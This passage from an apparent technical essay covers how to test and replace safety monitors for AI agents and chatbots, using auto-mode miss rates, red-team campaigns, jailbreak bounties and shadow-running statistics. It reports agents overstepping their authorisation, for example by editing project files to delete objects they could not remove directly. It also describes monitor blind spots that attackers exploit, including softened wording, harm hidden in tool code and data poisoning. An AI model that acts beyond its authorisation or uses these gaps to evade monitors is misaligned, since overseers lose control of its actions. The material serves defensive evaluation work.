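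The synthetic set gives a much narrower interval, from 4.3% to 7.3%, but covers a different kind of harm. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history. Consent is less often in doubt when an agent sends passwords to an unknown server, which may be why the monitor missed fewer of the synthetic cases.

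The choice of test set affects the decision about the second stage. The earlier calculation used the real cases and gave a break-even cost ratio of about 7,800, above which the first stage alone is cheaper. At the same prevalence, the synthetic cases give about 20,800. But if the stages differ on five real actions, sampling error alone could put the break-even ratio anywhere from about 3,900 to 25,000.

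### When the incumbent is a person

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve risky actions. In August 2026 Anthropic published results directly comparing this human review with the monitor. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

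The published totals are enough to rebuild the full paired table.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Monitor allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the monitor caught 89%. Only one of the two caught the command in 806 cases, and in 800 of those it was the monitor, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Replacing the testers with the monitor would mean missing 6 of the 143 commands the testers caught, or about 4%.

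Keeping both the monitor and human review would add little. Blocking a command when either one flagged it would catch 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the monitor alone, or one more for every 176 dangerous commands. If 1 command in 10,000 were dangerous, people would have to read about 1.8 million prompts for each extra catch. The testers caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that the monitor allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

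The comparison included no harmless commands, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored a perfect 1,053. The 0.4% false-positive rate comes from the March test, which used different cases and took place before the monitor was hardened after Apollo's attacks. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts, but nobody has counted how many of those refusals were false alarms.

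The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with no data of their own to lose. People working on their own projects may be more careful, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the monitor. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who got through that many prompts may also have been the ones who approved quickly from the start. With longer sessions, the study would probably have found an even lower catch rate for humans.

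The 89% figure is less reliable than the ranking. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it does not state how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few dozen, the monitor's rate is based on a few dozen cases rather than 1,053. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", whereas the monitor's known weakness is judging whether the user has consented.

### Why miss rates for one monitor differ so much

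An independent test published in April targeted that weakness. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for an agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they covered and how much damage a mistake could do. For each request, a fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel a stale job for one ticket, and similarly named jobs belonging to other people would be off limits.

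Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated containers with auto mode on, and took or attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus judged whether each action stayed within the authorised targets. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 44. The monitor stopped 27 of the 142 unsafe actions and missed the other 115, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 74% to 87%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions.

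Many of the unsafe actions were file edits inside the user's project, which the classifier does not check. In this test, the lists of jobs and stored objects were files in the project, and when the agent could not find the usual command for deleting an object, it often edited the list instead. Unchecked edits accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%).

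An owner needs both rates, because 81% is what a user of the whole system would have experienced in this test, while 70.3% covers only the part that a retrained classifier could improve. Even a perfect candidate would miss the same 51 edits unless Anthropic changed which actions the classifier checks.

| Test of auto mode | Harmful cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
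| Dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Unsafe actions on ambiguous tasks, checked by the classifier | 91 | 70.3% |
| All unsafe actions on ambiguous tasks | 142 | 81.0% |

Anthropic changed the monitor between some of these tests, but most of the variation in results probably comes from differences between the cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other, and they warn against comparing their rate directly with the 17%. A monitor that missed 11% of clear cases and 70% of ambiguous ones would miss 17% of a set in which one case in ten was ambiguous.

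The 81% miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks in the test. The file-deletion tasks supplied 84 of the 142 unsafe actions, and 78 of those got through. Without these tasks, the miss rate would be 64%. The higher figure is much more relevant to an owner whose agents manage infrastructure through files in a project than to one whose agents only write application code.

### Harmless twins and disputed labels

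Pairing each harmful case with a harmless one that looks the same can fill the gap left by the study of human approval. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each task has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on these tasks with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in place of Anthropic's own classifier model. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 3.9% of the twins. It had little chance of telling them apart, because they differed in code that the classifier was not given. Wu and colleagues propose a different monitor, Caper, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, examines what changed, and undoes the command if it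 blocks it. Caper blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the matching commands in the twins.

The twins are most informative about a version of Caper that had no access to the effects of commands. It reduced the share of dangerous tasks ending in harm from 71.6% to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the twins. Much of the reduction therefore came from a general tendency to block tasks.

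Errors in the labels can also change how useful a monitor looks. Wu and colleagues found that the automatic scoring on SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks in which an agent can cause harm, sometimes recorded harm where there was none. For example, it could count a text search for the name of a file-copying program as running the program. With the original labels, 22.9% of tasks ended in harm without a monitor and 16.0% with auto mode, a difference of 6.9 percentage points. With corrected labels, the rates were 19.7% and 14.8%, and the difference fell to 4.9 points. The corrected difference is still uncertain because auto mode ran inside Claude Code, while the unguarded agent ran in simpler software.

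### Catches that no other safeguard would make

On SABER, the agent avoided harm in about four-fifths of the tasks without a monitor, so a monitor could improve the outcome only in the rest. Ji and colleagues also compared whole tasks with and without a monitor, in this case auto mode. The agent safely completed 38 of 128 tasks without it and 42 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

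For chatbots, the main alternative safeguard is the model's own refusal. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and used a language model to reword them so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same aim. Karne sampled eight answers to each version from Google's open model Gemma-4-31B and counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

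Karne set the thresholds of seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts, then measured the share of harmful requests each caught. The table gives the results for the indirect versions.

| Monitor | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
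| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |

Every monitor was better at catching requests that the model would have refused anyway than requests it answered. The missed requests matter because softening a request's wording usually did not make the model's answer harmless. Karne found that, of the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one, 297 got an answer that two automatic graders both found harmful when judged against the original request. The monitors and the model seem to share a weakness, since both react to how openly a request states its aim.

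These results suggest measuring a monitor by the harm that it alone would stop. If the other safeguards stop a share s of harmful cases, and the monitor misses a share m of the remainder, then the share that gets through everything is

(1 − s) × m.

This measure can reverse the ranking of two monitors. The attention probe caught more of the indirect requests overall than Qwen3Guard did (45% versus 40%), but fewer of those that the model answered (22% versus 26%). About 41% of the harmful requests would therefore get past both the model and the monitor with the probe, compared with about 39% with Qwen3Guard.

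The same could happen in the invented company, where the candidate catches ten harmful actions a day that the deployed monitor misses, but misses five that the deployed monitor catches. Suppose a sandbox would have stopped seven of the ten anyway, but only one of the five. Switching to the candidate would then prevent three more harmful actions a day but let through four that are currently stopped. Since the candidate also raises more false alarms, it would be the worse choice at any cost ratio.

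A second monitor may add less than its catches suggest. In Karne's test, the best single monitor missed 153 of the 344 requests that the model answered only when they were softened. The best pair missed 108 when a flag from either monitor counted, but it also flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%. Loosening the single monitor's threshold until it also flagged 1.8% reduced its misses to 116, so the second monitor accounted for only eight more catches.

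Catching a harmful request still has some value when the model also refuses it. A model that refuses a request eight times may answer on the ninth, and an update can change what it refuses. A flag on a refused request can also lead the owner to an account worth reviewing. The owner should therefore keep counting all catches, but give more weight to those that no other safeguard would have made. Karne's study covered only single English requests and mainly one guarded model, so its exact rates may not carry over to other systems. The text monitors did show broadly the same pattern with a second model.

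### How the source of the cases favours one monitor

The invented company could collect its test cases in several ways. The table shows what would happen to the same two monitors with each, assuming people label every collected case correctly.

| Source of the harmful cases | Cases | Incumbent catches | Candidate catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every harmful action in a day | 100 | 80 (80%) | 85 (85%) |
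| The incumbent's flags | 80 | 80 (100%) | 75 (94%) |
| Incidents that the incumbent missed | 20 | 0 (0%) | 10 (50%) |
| Flags from either monitor | 90 | 80 (89%) | 85 (94%) |

If the company builds its test set from the incumbent's flags, the incumbent gets a perfect score and no candidate can beat it. If it uses a log of incidents that the incumbent missed, almost any candidate will look like an improvement. If it labels every action that either monitor flags, it leaves out the ten actions that both miss. This makes both catch rates too high but preserves the five-catch difference between the monitors.

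Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions illustrates the first problem. Some actions are in the set because an employee refused them, so human approval would by definition catch all of those. The August study avoided this by showing testers dangerous commands regardless of who was likely to catch them.

Candidates get a different advantage when the test resembles their training data. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests in all three wordings and on harmless prompts reworded the same way. Karne also reset the model's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

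| Test | Original monitor | Retrained monitor |
|---|---|---|
| New harmful requests, reworded like the training data: caught | 24% | 89% |
| 24 outside collections of harmful requests: caught | 44% | 55% |
| New ordinary prompts: false alarms | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Harmless prompts containing alarming words: false alarms | 0.4% | 9.4% |

None of the test requests appeared in the training data, but the gain was 65 percentage points on requests reworded by the same method as the training data and 11 on the outside collections. Harmless cases matter just as much. The retrained monitor raised fewer false alarms than the original on ordinary prompts, but more than 20 times as many on harmless questions such as how to kill a computer process. An earlier version, retrained on reworded harmful requests but not on reworded harmless ones, flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 16.1% when they were worded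 indirectly.

An owner can look for this advantage by recording where each case came from and comparing the monitors separately on each source. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with Claude Code's built-in classifier, using the same agent and the same underlying model for both monitors. On the tasks they built themselves, where the harm is in code that only Caper observes running, the share ending in harm fell from 62.7% with the built-in classifier to 6.9% with Caper. On SABER, which other researchers built, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. An owner considering Caper should expect a gain closer to the one on SABER, unless harm hidden inside tools is common in their own traffic.

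## Red-teaming and opponents who adapt

A labelled test set contains the same attacks whichever monitor the owner runs on it. In live use, some attackers notice what the monitor blocks and change their behaviour, so replacing the monitor also changes the harmful cases that follow. A monitor therefore has no single miss rate. It usually misses a larger share of the harm from people who have studied it than from people who have never thought about it, and how much larger depends on the skill and patience of those who have studied it.

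### The effective miss rate

Let a be the share of harmful attempts that come from people who have adapted to the monitor. The effective miss rate is

(1 − a) × (miss rate on fixed cases) + a × (miss rate against those who have adapted).

In the invented company, the incumbent misses 20% of fixed cases and the candidate misses 15%. Suppose that against people who have adapted to them, the incumbent misses 40% and the candidate misses 60%. The last column of the table accounts for the candidate's 2,000 extra false alarms a day.

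| Adapters' share of attempts (a) | Incumbent misses | Candidate misses | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 15% | 400 |
| 10% | 22% | 19.5% | 800 |
| 20% | 24% | 24% | none |
| 25% | 25% | 26.25% | none |
| 50% | 30% | 37.5% | none |

The candidate has fewer misses than the deployed monitor until *a* passes 20%. At 25%, it has more misses and also raises more false alarms, so it is the worse monitor at any cost ratio. It would still score better on a fixed test set of any size.

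Owners rarely know *a*, because the monitor doesn't flag successful evasions. Because *a* counts attempts, one person who tries 500 times matters as much as 500 people who try once. The value of *a* may also differ between the two monitors, since a monitor that blocks more people gives more of them a reason to adapt.

### Adaptation as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. An ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages and wrongly flagged 2 of 2,412 legitimate ones. Against a simulated spammer who knew the filter exactly and could make up to 20 small changes to each message, it missed all 481, while its false alarms stayed at 2. Two more cautious versions of the filter missed 124 and 165 of the original messages and all 481 of the altered ones. A test on only the original spam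 would have ranked the three versions clearly, but it would not have shown that all three failed against this spammer.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that checks whether each message could be disguised spam. It missed 93 of the altered messages and raised no false alarms. This result depends on knowing what the spammer can change and how hard each change is to make. The filter also assumes that every spammer uses a disguise whenever an easy one exists, so its formula would pass spam that could easily have been disguised but wasn't. It is designed for a = 1 and would do badly at a = 0.

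*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models disguise as a game in which one player publishes a classifier and the other may alter a case before the classifier judges it. The second player makes the change only if acceptance is worth more than the effort or expense of making it. In one example, a school admits pupils by the number of books in their home. That number predicts success until parents start buying books they never read.

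Suppose a monitor flags actions that score 60 or more, and attackers find it worthwhile to lower a score by at most 10 points. They can then get through with any action that would have scored below 70. If the owner lowers the threshold to 50, the monitor again catches everything that would have scored 60 or more undisguised, but it also flags harmless actions that score between 50 and 60. A candidate whose scores take more effort to lower needs a smaller threshold change, which adds fewer false alarms. Tests on fixed cases do not measure how much effort it takes to lower a score.

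Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal classifier when the costs of changing a case have a simple structure. They proved that the problem is computationally intractable for general costs. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can always find even a local optimum. Hardt and colleagues also argue that keeping the classifier secret is unreliable, because details leak and outsiders can learn about it from its decisions. In practice, an owner has to test a monitor by having people attack it.

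### Time-ordered tests in malware detection

Researchers who build malware detectors faced opponents who adapt long before anyone monitored language models. Their main remedy is to train a detector only on older software and test it on newer software. If they instead split the software at random, regardless of year, the detector may be trained on one variant of a malicious program and tested on close variants of it, which inflates its test score.

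Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, trained malware detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 to 2018, keeping malware at a realistic 10% or so of the apps. They found that evaluations with unrealistic dates and proportions of malware had hidden performance losses of up to 50% in well-known detectors.

Malware detectors still do worse on apps newer than their training data. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) assembled 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025 and scored detectors by F1, which combines precision with the share of malware caught. For six detectors that examined an app's files without running it, average F1 was 89% to 92% on apps from the same period as the training data, 39% to 44% on later apps, and 28% to 36% on apps from later still, with wide variation around these averages.

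Some of that loss may not come from a weaker ability to recognise malware. One detector's F1 fell from 92% to 40% and then to 36%, while its AUROC fell from 98% to 82% and then rose to 84%. F1 depends on the threshold and on how common malware is in the test, as well as on how well the detector ranks cases. Correcting the threshold may therefore recover part of the loss, as with a probe after a model update.

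Some newer systems seem to lose less accuracy over time. In *Moirae* (2026), a malware detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% accuracy in 2017 to 62% in 2021, while a system of AI agents with no such training stayed between about 87% and 92%. But this may not be a fair time-ordered test, because if the models behind the agents were trained after 2021, they may already have learned about malware from the test years.

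A monitor's owner can copy the method by training the candidate on data from before a certain date and testing both monitors on attacks collected afterwards. But the attackers in that later data were facing the incumbent, and nobody has tried to evade the candidate. In the example with a = 25%, the owner would measure a miss rate of 25% for the incumbent and perhaps 15% for the candidate, but the candidate's rate would rise to 26.25% once attackers adapted to it. To estimate that later rate before deployment, the owner needs a red team to attack the candidate on the owner's behalf.

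### Apollo's re-test of auto mode

Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking auto mode, Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent. Its report, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), describes how the team inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions, ran existing monitor benchmarks, and used a dynamic form of red-teaming. Apollo showed Anthropic one set of successful attacks but kept a separate set for the re-test described earlier.

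The held-out set matters because a developer can fix the attacks it has been shown without fixing similar ones. On that set, as noted earlier, the new version caught about half of the old version's misses and missed about 2% of its catches. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets combined fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had worked on, so it probably makes the monitor look slightly better than it is. If the old version had missed 12% of the held-out set alone, the two changes would have brought the rate to about 7.8%.

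The 2% loss sounds trivial, but it applies to a much larger group than the gain does. If the old version misses a share m of some kind of attack, and the same proportions hold, the hardened version misses

0.5m + 0.02(1 − m).

This is an improvement only if m is above about 3.8%. If the old version missed 1% of one kind of harm, the hardened version would miss about 2.5%. Apollo's attacks were built to find the monitor's weak points, so the old version probably missed more of them than it would of ordinary harmful actions. An opponent who finds one of the new gaps can use it repeatedly, so the owner should examine each case that the old version caught and the hardened version misses.

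Anthropic's post gives no false-positive rate for the hardened version. In the invented company, cutting the miss rate from 12% to 7% would catch five more harms a day. If hardening also raised the false-positive rate from the older version's 0.4% to 0.5%, it would add about 1,000 false alarms a day, and would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 200 times as bad as a false alarm. If the extra context that Anthropic gave the monitor also reduced false alarms, the change would be worthwhile however bad a miss was relative to a false alarm, provided the gain held for ordinary harm.

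In the re-test, the hardening also helped against attacks Anthropic had not seen. Finding out how the hardened monitor performs against someone who has studied it would take another round of attacks. Apollo expects new versions of a monitor to trigger such rounds in future.

### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more red-teaming results for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. It trains them largely on artificial examples generated from written rules. The red-teamers mainly sought a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field.

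In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on ten questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. They submitted 113 reports, but no jailbreak got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

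The same paper describes a later version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the 4,720 hours were spent on the prototype and provide little evidence about its successor. In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to attack it. It counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours, and one participant found a universal jailbreak. Participants had some advantages that real attackers lack, including an automatic grader that showed whether an answer was detailed enough.

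For the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design and compared it with three new systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of eight questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
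| First generation, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with an activation probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate of discoveries, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the system were no better than the rebuilt first generation, and the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems were spread at random over the attempts, red-teamers would still have found at most one in the final system about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and for the later campaigns Anthropic replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward and gave red-teamers more guidance. These changes probably made the later campaigns more demanding, which would favour the new system, but nobody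 can separate their effect from the monitor's.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but these figures measure different things. The 0.38% was a statistically insignificant increase over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% was the share of live traffic that the final system flagged over a month. Compared with the rebuilt first generation, at 0.073%, the fall is about a third. The conference abstract of the second paper gives a rate of 0.036%, which matches the two-stage system in the longer preprint, not the final one. Anyone quoting these results should check that the refusal rate and the red-teaming record belong to the same version.

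### What hours without a success can show

If red-teamers attack a system for T hours without finding a way through, the owner can be 95% confident that similar attackers would succeed at a rate below about 3/T per hour, assuming discoveries occur at a constant average rate. This is the rule of three with hours in place of cases. The final system went 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, so the limit is about one per 580 hours. At that limit, attackers who spent 10,000 hours on it altogether could still expect about 17 discoveries.

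The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful, because people learn during a test. In Anthropic's public test, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, so a five-day test would have recorded no complete successes.

The result also depends on who is attacking. Participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. An owner who expects attackers that skilled should hire similarly skilled testers, even if the budget covers fewer hours.

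Attacks on a monitored system sometimes fail because of a safeguard other than the monitor. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its coding agent succeeded against any of three models with auto mode on. The attempts repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, so if repeats of a scenario tend to have the same outcome, the upper limit on the success rate is about 4% rather than 0.4%. Only 0.09% of attempts on Anthropic's latest models succeeded even without auto mode or other added safeguards, so the monitor had almost nothing to stop.

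The miss rate against attackers who adapt depends on how long each gap stays open as well as how often attackers find one. Once they have a working method, the monitor may miss nearly all of their attempts until the owner closes the gap. Suppose attackers take an average of 60 days to find a gap and the owner takes six days to close it. If every adapted attempt succeeds while a gap is open and none does otherwise, the adapted miss rate is 6/66, or about 9%. If the owner needs only two days, it is about 3%. To compare two monitors, the owner needs to know how long each resists a red team of equal skill and how quickly each can be repaired.

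### How often to replace a monitor

The main argument for frequent replacement is that attackers' knowledge of the old monitor becomes outdated. In the example where a = 25%, the incumbent misses 25% and the candidate will eventually miss 26.25%. Suppose attackers need 30 days to adapt to the candidate, and until then it misses only 15%. The candidate then has a lower average miss rate than the incumbent if it is replaced within 270 days. An owner who replaces monitors often could therefore benefit from a candidate that would be worse in the long run.

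That benefit shrinks if old evasion methods also work on the new monitor, as some probably will if the two monitors have similar training data. If the candidate misses 40% of adapted attempts from the first day, its overall miss rate starts at 21.25%, and the 270-day period shrinks to 120 days. The extra false alarms and the cost of switching shorten it further.

Kan and colleagues conclude that malware detectors need regular retraining and re-tuning to stay stable, which supports updating. Anthropic also notes that it left its classifiers unchanged during the public test, but in real use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers if it found a weakness.

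However, a retrained monitor can miss attacks that the old one caught. When Dalvi and colleagues let their spammer and filter take turns adapting, the contest never settled in the main scenario they tested. A filter retrained on the latest spam stopped recognising tricks that had disappeared from it, and the spammer could then return to them. Auto mode showed a milder form of this problem in Apollo's re-test, where it missed some cases it had caught before. The owner can guard against this by keeping every known attack in both the training data and a separate regression test, or by running the old monitor alongside the new one and acting on a flag from either, though the second option produces more false alarms.

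Retraining also needs trustworthy labels. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that up to 10,000 new apps a day enter Google's store, while an average company could review about 80 a day by hand. *CITADEL* (2025) also describes sustained labelling of Android malware as impractical. An owner who uses the incumbent's decisions as labels instead will mark the harms it missed as harmless and train the candidate to miss them too.

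Attackers could deliberately make this worse, because they write some of the traffic that the owner collects as training data. Dalvi and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the data used to train their first filter, and their results offer no protection if somebody has. The danger depends on where the data come from. Sharma and colleagues took their harmless examples from contractors instead of live traffic, which gives ordinary users no direct way to influence them. But such examples may resemble real traffic less closely, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that more representative data could improve their classifiers.

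Thorough testing also delays repairs. An owner who replaced the monitor every month and ran a two-week red-team campaign on each candidate would spend half the time waiting for results. When attackers are already using a gap, it makes more sense to release a narrow fix once it has passed the regression test and a check on false alarms, and to red-team it afterwards. A full retraining can change the monitor's behaviour on any kind of case, so its release can wait for the red team's results unless the incumbent is failing badly.

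## Running both monitors on live traffic

A red team shows what determined attackers could do to the candidate. The owner can see how the candidate handles everything else through shadow running, in which both monitors score every live action but only the incumbent's decisions take effect. Unlike staged tests, shadow running uses real cases in their real proportions, but these cases come without labels.

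### How shadow running works

1. The owner fixes both thresholds, the rule for choosing which actions to label, and the rule for stopping.
2. The system sends the candidate a copy of every action, with the context it would receive if it were in charge.
3. The system stores both decisions and both scores, along with whatever a reviewer will need to judge the action later.
4. The owner sorts the actions into four groups, according to which monitors flagged them.
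5. Reviewers label a sample of the actions on which the monitors disagree, without being told which monitor raised the flag.

In the invented company, one day of shadow running would give these groups. The owner can count the actions in each group immediately but needs labels to learn how many are harmful.

| Flagged by | Actions | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors | 4,075 | 75 |
| Incumbent only | 1,005 | 5 |
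| Candidate only | 3,010 | 10 |
| Neither | 991,910 | 10 |

The unlabelled counts show on the first day that the candidate would raise 7,085 flags, more than the 6,000 the staff can read. The owner can then raise the candidate's threshold and start again before anyone has labelled an action.

The staff read the incumbent's flags anyway, so the candidate adds only the 3,010 actions that it alone flags. After reading the incumbent's 5,080 flags, the staff have time for 920 more. They could label a random 31% of the candidate's extra flags and count each labeled flag about 3.3 times.

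Shadow running has two other drawbacks. The candidate has to process all million actions, which is expensive if it is a language model. Each day, the ten harmful actions that only the candidate flags still go ahead unless a reviewer reads them in time to stop them.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, turns shadow running into a formal test called DISCERN. It starts from the fact that two monitors that make the same decision on a case incur the same loss on it, whatever the true label is. Let D be the candidate's loss on a case minus the incumbent's, and let A be 1 if the monitors disagree and 0 if they agree. The average difference in loss is then

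Δ = E[D] = E[D × A],

because D is zero wherever A is zero. If ρ is the share of cases on which the monitors disagree and B is the largest loss that one decision can cause, Δ cannot be greater than B × ρ. A positive Δ means that the candidate is worse.

The test has two tiers, the first of which needs no labels. The owner chooses a tolerance ε, the largest average loss they will accept, and updates an upper confidence limit on ρ as traffic arrives. Once B times that limit falls below ε, the candidate cannot be worse by ε or more, and DISCERN certifies it.

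If the monitors disagree too often for that, reviewers label some of the disagreements in the second tier. Each disagreement has a known probability of selection, and DISCERN weights its label by the inverse of that probability, so a case with a one-in-four chance counts four times. DISCERN then uses the labels to calculate an interval for Δ that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value throughout the test. The owner can therefore check the interval after every label and stop as soon as it lies below ε or above zero, which an ordinary test does not allow.

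The selection probabilities may depend on the monitors' scores or on another model's assessment of the case. As long as every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of selection, even a hostile model could only waste labels. However, selection must not depend on how the case turned out. The guarantee would no longer hold if the company added an action to the sample because a customer had complained about it, so the company needs to keep incident reports in a separate file.

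Balachandran replayed this test on 715 pairs of old and new classifiers, whose true difference was known, and on 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models. With a tolerance of one percentage point, DISCERN certified 56% of the harmless updates without labels. For those whose old and new versions disagreed too often for the first tier, it needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when reviewers labelled every case. It detected 98.6% of the updates that were worse by two points or more and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

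The paper is a single-author preprint, and nearly all its tests were on ordinary classification of texts, documents and images. The 56% also depends on which updates Balachandran chose to include. Many of them, such as retraining with a new random seed, changed almost no decisions, whereas a candidate retrained to catch more harm should change some decisions.

Running both monitors mainly reduces how much the company has to label. The paired test described earlier needs about 470 harmful cases, and the company would have to label 4.7 million random actions to find them. Those actions take 4.7 days to arrive, and the monitors disagree on about 19,000 of them. If reviewers label only these disagreements, about 70 of which are harmful, they get the same evidence about which monitor catches more harmful actions. The company still has to wait the 4.7 days, and longer if it wants to check the results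 continuously.

Attackers can also make the interval less reliable by changing the traffic. When Balachandran changed the data in sudden bursts, the interval missed the moving average at some point in 15.6% of streams instead of the intended 5%. When the calculation was restarted every 2,000 cases, the interval missed the average in 6.5% of the restarted periods. Restarting that often does not suit the company, because 2,000 of its actions contain an average of only 0.2 harmful ones.

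DISCERN can also divide one error budget among a series of updates. This limits false certificates, but each correct certificate still allows a loss of just under ε, and these losses can add up over successive updates (bio-creep).

### Where unequal costs break the zero-label tier

The company's monitors disagree on 0.4% of actions. If every error counted equally, the first tier would soon certify the candidate at Balachandran's tolerance of 1%. It would also certify a monitor that never flags anything, because that monitor would disagree with the incumbent only on the 5,080 actions the incumbent flags, or 0.5% of all actions.

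Counting errors by their cost prevents this mistake but makes the first tier useless. If a miss is as bad as 400 false alarms, then B is 400, and the limit on the difference is

400 × 0.004015 ≈ 1.6 false alarms per action.

The incumbent's total expected cost is 0.013 false alarms per action. The certificate would therefore guarantee that the candidate's expected cost is at most about 120 times the incumbent's current one. Guaranteeing that the cost rises by no more than 10% would require the monitors to disagree on no more than about three actions a day.

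The owner can tighten the limit without labels by using the direction of each disagreement. When only the candidate flags an action, it adds at most one false alarm. It can add a miss only on the 1,005 actions that only the incumbent flags. The limit then falls to about 0.4, which is still 31 times the incumbent's cost. But if the candidate kept all of the incumbent's flags and added 3,010 of its own, the largest possible increase would be 0.003, or 23% of the incumbent's cost. A zero-label certificate could be useful in that case, for instance when the owner only lowers a threshold.

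In most other cases the owner needs labels. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 15 harmful disagreements a day, because each one counts 400 times as much as a harmless one. Labelling every disagreement for about five and a half days, or about 22,000 actions, would give a 95% interval of about plus or minus 10% of the incumbent's cost. This interval assumes a single calculation at the end.

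### Reviewer error

These calculations assume that reviewers are always right. In the example, 4,000 of the 4,015 daily disagreements involve harmless actions, so even a low rate of calling harmless actions harmful can produce more false catches than real ones. If reviewers make that mistake 1% of the time and recognise every harmful action, they will wrongly label about 40 harmless actions as harmful each day, while correctly identifying 15 harmful ones.

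| | Candidate alone flags | Incumbent alone flags |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless but labelled harmful | 30 | 10 |
| Apparent extra catches | 40 | 15 |

The candidate now seems to catch 25 more harmful actions a day than the incumbent, but it really catches only five more. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.001 for a split of 40 to 15, so one day of labels would seem enough to show that the candidate catches more. The apparent break-even cost ratio falls from 400 to about 79, so a company for which a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms would switch and be worse off.

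This error favours whichever monitor raises more false alarms. A candidate that raised 3,000 extra alarms, all false, would seem to have made 30 extra catches. Overlooking harmful actions distorts the comparison much less here. If reviewers missed a fifth of them and made no other errors, the split would be 8 to 4.

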